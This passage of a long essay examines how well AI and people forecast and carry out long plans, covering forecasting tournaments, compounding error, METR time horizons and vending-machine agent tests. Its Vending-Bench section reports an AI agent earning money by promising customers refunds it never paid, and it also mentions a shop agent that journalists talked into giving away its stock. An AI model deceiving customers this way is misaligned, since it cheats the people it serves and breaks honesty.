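Large amounts of data do not always help prediction. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) describes a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran using the study's data. Participating researchers received nearly 13,000 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they could also see six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict those outcomes for the other half.

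The organisers compared each entry with someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the entry) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1. The best of the 160 teams reached only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. The teams tended to mispredict the same families, whichever method they used.

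In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to try to find out where the error came from. They divide it into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error comes from what the data leave out, such as a death in the family after the last survey or a relationship that no interviewer asked about. Learning error occurs when the algorithm fails to find patterns that the data contain. It could easily miss them with about 2,100 families to learn from and 13,000 variables. Even if no variable were related to school grades, about 13 would show a correlation strong enough that chance should produce it only once in a thousand times.

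Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Their interviews also show why the low scores don't establish a ceiling for every possible mind, since a forecaster who could talk to the families would know things no survey had recorded, and one with data on millions of families would have less learning error. The contest included no human forecasters, so we can't tell from it whether people come closer to the limit than machines do.

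### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI with people directly since 2024. In each tournament, AI bots answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters, without seeing the forecasters' answers. The questions range from wars to company results, and the outcomes are known within months. One question in the spring of 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

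Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and does the same for the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring 2026, and Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest.

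| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not reported here |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about 0.3%. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in more than nine seasons out of ten.

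The professionals still had an advantage as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. The bots owed part of their success to averaging their forecasts. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus also found that the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

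People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. People came first and second in spring 2026, ahead of a bot from the start-up Preseen. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot then won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

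A Cup has too few questions for one victory to show who is better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that only two of the ten leading people from spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. Still, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind after seeing how the bots performed and how well the newest models solved open problems in mathematics.

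Specialised bots forecast much better than ordinary language models given simple instructions. The bots split a question into smaller ones, search for news and combine several models' answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup, while a plain bot using one of Anthropic's models ranked 33rd among the 54 people and bots that had answered most of the questions. The difference suggests that organising the work well can greatly improve forecasts even when the underlying model stays the same.

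Finance has produced some striking claims that are hard to judge. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) found that an AI from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings in 40 of 50 cases. If each case had been a coin toss, a result that good would happen about once in 80,000 tries. But large American companies report earnings above the analysts' estimate roughly three quarters of the time, so a forecaster could often beat the analysts just by adding a little to their figures.

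### ForecastBench and its critics

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A computer generates the other half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes an earlier round in which superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language model. At the time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

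Cowen was closer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, for which forecasters can't simply look up a past rate.

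The human forecasts in this comparison came from a single day in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems had answered other questions since then. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-November Alexander was still citing the July result.

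Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a new round will also become outdated, because the machines will keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's team, sells superforecasters' predictions. It says language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

Good Judgment also points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the test had shown it. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, investigated how much the AI systems added to those prices. ForecastBench converts the Brier score B into an index,

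100 × (1 − √B)

on which someone who always says 50% scores 50. The institute's own test models scored about 51.5 on market questions without the prices and 68.1 with them. If they had simply repeated the prices, they would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

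The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, scoring about 75.6 and 76.6 on the index. The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so the comparison with Cassi is less unfair than it first appears. But it still measures how well each side corrects a crowd's forecast, which is a narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

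The choice of questions may also hide differences in ability. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the market gives an event a 97% chance and that probability is correct, the market's expected Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.029. A forecaster who knew the outcome for certain would score 0, an expected improvement of only 0.029. At a correct price of 60%, the expected improvement would be 0.24. A test with many nearly settled questions will therefore give good forecasters similar scores even if their abilities differ.

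A reader of the institute's earlier results objected that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a model that ties with the group probably beats the typical superforecaster.

### A ceiling or a crossing

Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" and admits he has never found a decisive refutation of it. He argues that if AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026 he expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive after two.

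A tie alone doesn't show whether AI has reached a ceiling or is on its way past people. Suppose a team of people has a Brier score of 0.085, and AI halves the distance between its own score and the floor every year. The next table compares a world in which people are almost at the floor with one in which they are far above it.

| Time | AI's score if the floor is 0.080 | AI's score if the floor is 0.040 |
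|---|---|---|
| A year before the tie | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| The tie | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| A year later | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Two years later | 0.081 | 0.051 |

AI eventually beats people in both worlds, but in the one with the high floor its margin is so small that Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say it has not meaningfully outperformed anyone.

The Metaculus bots gained almost 19 points in the nine months or so before spring 2026. At that rate they would have been several points ahead of the professionals by summer, but they were still slightly behind. This is only weak evidence for a ceiling, because the scores had moved erratically before, getting worse in the first half of 2025 even as the models improved, and the change from spring to summer was far too small to distinguish from chance.

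Detecting a small lead takes many questions. The spring comparison used 99, which left an uncertainty of about 3.6 points in either direction. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. At the present rate of about a hundred questions a season, Metaculus would need more than four years. Alexander's two years will therefore be enough only if AI gains a large lead or someone runs a much larger test.

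If AI does stop near the human level, the reason might be how it works. A system that stays close to market prices will be about as accurate as the market, however predictable the world is. *Not So Fast* describes a test on the American central bank's interest-rate decisions in which an AI that relied on market trackers could only follow them. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts when the news moved the markets, and they were right. A system that learned when to disagree with the crowd would not have this ceiling.

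The human level may also rise, because professional forecasters who consult AI will improve as it does. The forecasters and the AI could remain tied indefinitely even if both were getting much better. To avoid this problem, a test has to limit people to the simple automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

Election forecasts show that the crowd, at least, has not reached the lowest possible error. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. In Iowa, the only race where the two favoured different candidates, the superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and the market gave him 43%. But the races all took place on one day, so a single national swing could have affected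 many of them. The scores also assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, where the count was still too close to call. A Republican win there would have raised them to 0.108 and 0.130. One race could therefore change the scores by more than the gap between the two forecasters, so 16 races are too few to show how far either is from the limit.

### How accuracy falls with time

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. Strategy often depends on events years away, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead the event is. Tetlock found that experts' predictions of events about five years away were close to chance on many questions.

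A simple model shows why. Imagine a country with two parties, where each year there is a 10% chance that power changes hands, and nothing gives any warning. The best forecast of whether today's ruling party will be in power n years from now is

q = ½ × (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

The floor on the Brier score, q(1 − q), then rises quickly towards the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%.

| Years ahead | Best possible forecast | Lowest expected Brier score |
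|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.148 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.223 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.247 |

If a far better forecaster could foresee any change of power a full year in advance, each of its forecasts would be as good as an ordinary forecast over a period one year shorter. Its one-year forecast would be perfect, and the floor for two years would fall from 0.148 to 0.090. The floor for ten years would fall only from 0.247 to 0.245. Better foresight greatly improves forecasts of the near future but barely changes distant ones, much as better measurements extend a weather forecast by only a few days.

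Forecasters can predict some events further ahead than others. Demographers can say roughly how many 70-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because those people are already 50. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage. A plan that relied only on slow, regular trends could therefore extend far into the future.

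### Predicting the effects of a decision

A planner needs to know what will happen if it takes one action instead of another, but the tournaments rarely test this. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody knows how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

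Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner. Suppose that voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weak. A bad economy will then be more likely in the years after a Democratic victory, even if the victory does no harm. To find the effect of the victory, a planner has to compare cases in which everything else is the same. A forecaster could try this by estimating the probability of every combination of the other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a person to consider but not for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has tested how well it works.

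Testing such forecasts is difficult because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect, then check whether an AI predicted it. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could show how much accuracy an AI loses when it goes from predicting events to predicting the results of its choices.

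Forecasts of AI itself have been poor in a way that suggests they could be improved. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems with prizes of $1 million each, by the end of the year. OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. This case alone proves little, since events correctly given a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Forecasters who noticed that pattern could correct for it and reduce the error.

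## Why long plans fail and how correction helps

Even a planner who can predict the effect of each action fairly well may fail at a long plan, because any of its many actions can go wrong. The steps' chances of success multiply, so a plan becomes less likely to succeed as it gets longer, even without chaos or hidden information. This is called compounding error. If it makes most long plans fail, no matter who makes them, Barak and Edelman are right to doubt that an AI's long strategies would be worth much more than a manager's short ones.

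### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a plan has n steps and each succeeds with probability p. If the failures are independent and a single one ruins everything, the whole plan succeeds with probability

pⁿ

A ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step has about a 35% chance of succeeding overall (0.9¹⁰). With twenty steps the chance falls to 12%, and with fifty it falls to about 0.5%. A planner would need a 98.6% success rate at each step to have even odds of completing fifty.

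In talks in 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, applied this reasoning to language models, which write an answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and later tokens cannot correct the error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, fewer than one in a hundred answers of 500 tokens would be correct. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require redesigning the models.

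Language models have since produced much longer work that is correct. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal mistake, the proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being right. But Lean rejects faulty lines, so the writer can replace them. LeCun's formula applies only to a writer who cannot go back to check and revise the work.

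### Catching and repeating failed steps

Now let the planner of the ten-step plan check every step, notice 95% of the failures and repeat the step each time. Of all attempts, 90% succeed, 9.5% fail and lead to a repeat, and 0.5% fail without anyone noticing. A step ends only in success or in an unnoticed failure, so its eventual chance of success is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.005) ≈ 99.4%

and ten such steps succeed together about 95% of the time. The improvement costs little, because the plan takes about eleven attempts on average instead of ten.

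| Share of failures the planner notices | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 99% | 89% |

Errors still compound in the last column, but much more slowly. A planner who notices 95% of failures can make a plan about 19 times longer with the same odds of success. A more intelligent planner could therefore do better both by making fewer mistakes and by noticing more of them. How many it can notice also depends on the task. A programmer can run a test within seconds, but when results take years to arrive, later steps will already have built on a mistake before the planner can discover it.

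If one of the ten steps allows no second attempt, such as launching a rocket or firing a key employee, its failure rate stays at 10% and the plan's chance of success falls from 95% to 86%. With three such steps, it falls to 70%. A sensible planner would spend most of the effort on those steps, rehearsing them or putting them off until more is known. In a plan with one such step, raising that step's success rate to 99% through preparation would bring the plan's chance of success up to 94%.

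Retries and backups also don't help if the same cause defeats every attempt. If a builder's map shows the wrong river, the crew won't find the bridge however many times it goes back. But shared causes make the simplest version of the plan, with no retries or backups, safer. Suppose that all ten steps rely on one assumption, that the assumption is false 10% of the time, and that nothing else can go wrong. Each step still fails 10% of the time, but the steps all fail together, so the plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of the 35% expected if the steps failed independently.

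### Several routes and the multiple-stage fallacy

Many goals can be reached in more than one way. If a planner has five independent routes, each a ten-step plan with a 35% chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%

This assumes that the planner has the time and resources to try them all and that a failed attempt doesn't spoil the next. Someone crossing a mountain range can often turn back and try another pass, but a conspirator whose first attempt fails may be imprisoned before making a second.

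People who estimate a plan's chances by multiplying often forget the other routes. Yudkowsky calls this and two related errors the "multiple-stage fallacy". The best-known example is from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, they gave Trump a chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but the method had a fault that was visible beforehand. The correct formula for stages A, B and C is

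P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A candidate who has survived three stages has proved stronger than expected, so the probabilities for later stages should be higher. If Silver had used 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, his combined estimate would have been 19%.

Yudkowsky also complains that people hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely, even one that has already happened. The opposite mistake is at least as common among people making their own plans. They see that each step is likely to work and feel confident about the whole plan without multiplying the probabilities. To learn how often long plans actually succeed, we have to look at machines and people carrying them out.

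### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers pay experts to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and record how long each one takes. Then they run an agent on each task six times and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, because agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

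| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

The last figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that its figures for how long the new, longer tasks take humans are mostly estimates.

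Progress has been faster than METR's own staff expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Opus 4.6 had already reached half that figure by early March, and the forecast looked much too conservative. The model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, though, because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

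The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) also reported that one correction to its own statistics in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

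An AI with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do every week-long job. One of the measure's main authors listed its limits in a January post for METR (2026). Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and none involve working with others, as most projects that take people months do. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

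### Whether agents have a half-life

The multiplication argument makes a testable prediction about how success should fall with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

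An agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If T is the length of task it completes half the time, the length it completes with probability q is T × ln q / ln 0.5. This is about a third of T for 80% success and about one seventieth for 99%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fit this formula, at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

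People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, but warned that pooling results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

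In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* adopts a curve with one more parameter, k, which can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked without failing. Every model tested had a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, and k was about 0.37 for humans.

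| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 | If k = 0.6 (AI agents) | If k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents are therefore more likely to complete long tasks than simple compounding implies, and more likely to fail at short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes if the failure rate were constant but only about 40 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". According to an estimate in METR's January post, measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty.

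Much useful work needs that sort of reliability, so the choice of curve affects how soon machines could do it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in just under two years under the constant-rate model, or in about three years if k is 0.6.

An agent's failure rate can seem to fall over time even if the agent doesn't correct its mistakes. Suppose it lacks the skill for half of the tasks and fails those early, but finds the rest easy. The tasks it is still working on after an hour are then mostly easy ones, so its failure rate seems to fall. Some of METR's results fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips had caused all the failures, it would rarely have failed the same task in all six runs. More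 attempts would not have helped with the tasks it always failed, but a more skilled model might have done them on the first try.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a further departure from simple compounding in results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but difficulty rises steeply above 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time a task takes people is only a rough substitute for the number of chances to fail.

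### A million steps without a mistake

Researchers can isolate compounding error by giving a machine a task in which every step is easy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It needed no knowledge and no plan, only steady execution. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with even odds is

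n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can make a task ten times longer feasible. Larger models did complete many more steps than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single step.

Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To learn why, they edited the record of the model's earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones, and larger models did no better. This is worse than pⁿ assumes, because pⁿ treats errors as independent. Models that reasoned at length before each answer did not have this weakness, and the best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than a thousand steps in a single turn.

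Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would have less than a one in 10⁹⁰⁰ chance of finishing without an error. The team used a small, cheap model and split the puzzle into single moves. They asked the model for each move repeatedly, starting afresh each time, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

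When a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, a vote that stops at a lead of v gives the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

At p = 99.8% and v = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about 8 in a billion, so a run of a million moves has about a 99% chance of containing no errors. The extra computation is modest, since most votes end after three answers. In the 1950s, von Neumann showed that engineers could use similar methods to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts.

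Voting works only if the model is right more often than wrong and its errors don't coincide. At a position where the model gives the right move just 40% of the time, the same vote would lower the success rate to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from reasoning that had gone wrong. They also told the model which strategy to follow and showed it the exact position before every move. Their result refutes the claim that errors must overwhelm any long chain of steps, but we can't infer much from it about plans in which nobody knows the right strategy or the current situation.

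### Running a shop

Running a small business is closer to the kind of plan that Barak and Edelman had in mind. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs, put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email, sets prices and restocks. No single decision is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Several models assumed that goods had arrived on the day they were due, sent someone to stock the machine, and never recovered when this failed. A competent shopkeeper would have recovered from that mistake within a day. In one run, the agent decided that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

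Later models have become much steadier. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a harder version of the test, covering a simulated year, with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the best model three months before. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so even the steadier model fell far short. This is direct evidence that much better performance is possible, though nobody has tested how close a skilled person would come to that figure. Opus 4.6 also made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, which might have been very expensive if customers could sue or leave reviews.

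In Anthropic's Project Vend, a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, a Claude model lost about a fifth of its starting funds within roughly a month in 2025. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. In a second phase, Anthropic added newer models, better records and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the change to these procedures, which caught errors before they reached a customer. They worked less well against people who tried to fool the agent. When journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

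### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers work that the company's own staff needed done. It estimates that in October 2026 agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

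The estimated speed of this improvement depends on the curve assumed. On Ord's original model, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon doubled every seven or eight months. If k is 0.6, it doubled about every four and a half months. Staff may also have given the agents harder jobs as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit the usual forecasts. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success on real work was about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam says the gap has been growing.

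Part of the gap may come from how people choose tasks. METR's researchers check that their tasks are possible and clearly described, whereas staff at a company may assign tasks that are neither. If one task in ten were impossible as described, no agent could succeed more than 90% of the time, and its 80% horizon would shrink drastically while its 50% horizon changed much less. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection. The OpenAI figures look somewhat like this. An agent with a constant failure rate that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes, which is three times as long as Naam's estimate. Still, real work includes badly described tasks, and a good employee would ask what the manager meant.

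Judgement seems to be a weak point too. METR's November update included tasks that no program can score, such as designing a test of AI that METR itself could use. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. They did rate one recent model's work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

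These results suggest that the trend on METR's chart may not carry over directly to business or politics. But they don't show a ceiling near the human level, because people meet the standard that the machines miss. They fit the table of retries better. Agents now get through a week's work when a test reveals each error at once. But when only a thoughtful person would notice that something has gone wrong, an agent that misses the error carries it into everything that follows.

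### How people's large projects turn out

People's long plans often go wrong. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, from dams to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% finished on or under budget. Only 8.5% met both their budget and schedule, and 0.5% met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

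| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Averages hide the worst cases. Among computer projects, 18% overran by more than half, and those overran by 447% on average.

Most of these projects nevertheless produced something that worked. Sydney's opera house opened ten years late at about 15 times its original budget, and is now among the most admired buildings in the world. Its builders corrected their errors by spending more time and money, which is how big projects usually survive. A plan without spare time and money, or with a rival who would use the delay, would have failed. The size of an overrun also depends on the original forecast. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate costs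 on purpose to win approval, so some of what looks like bad planning is deliberate.

The differences between types of project suggest that much of the trouble is avoidable. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels. Workers who install one badly find out soon, lose little and do the next one better. A nuclear power station is more like one enormous object that produces no power until nearly all of it works, and each builder may complete only one or two. Flyvbjerg therefore advises planners to build from small repeated modules, to plan slowly while changes are cheap and then to build fast, before conditions change. He also advises them to base budgets on the record of similar projects instead of on their own list of steps.

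If people already planned about as well as possible, such simple advice would help little. A planner who followed it consistently might outperform most human organisations, and a machine would have no career incentive to promise too much. But not every project can be built from repeated modules, as a solar farm can. A tunnel through unknown rock remains risky for any planner until someone drills into the rock. The evidence on modules also comes from comparing very different technologies, which differ in more than how people plan them.

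### What an infinite time horizon would mean

If agents correct their mistakes faster than they make them, their time horizons could in principle grow without limit. METR's January post mentions a good argument that an AI as general as a person would have an infinite horizon, because people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes. The date when machines might replace programmers depends heavily on how this growth speeds up. In one model by the AI Futures Project, changing that assumption alone moves the date between 2028 and 2050.

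Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would be much more modest than unlimited intelligence. A time horizon resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, which can grow towards infinity while the success rate rises only from 99% towards 100%. A system with an infinite horizon on METR's measure would do the kinds of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability, at any length. It could still lack abilities that those tasks don't test, such as originality or learning from a handful of examples. The measure also could not distinguish it from a system that solves far harder problems than any in the suite, or solves the same ones with much less computing power.

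## What cannot be worked out without data, experiments and time

Even a planner that made no mistakes would have to know which steps to take, and that can depend on facts nobody has observed yet. A chemist may have to mix two substances to learn what they do together, and a doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a drug prolongs lives. If thought can replace most of this work, a superintelligence could soon act on knowledge that people would need decades to gather. Otherwise, the time experiments take will limit its progress, as it does for people.

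### Three frames of a falling apple

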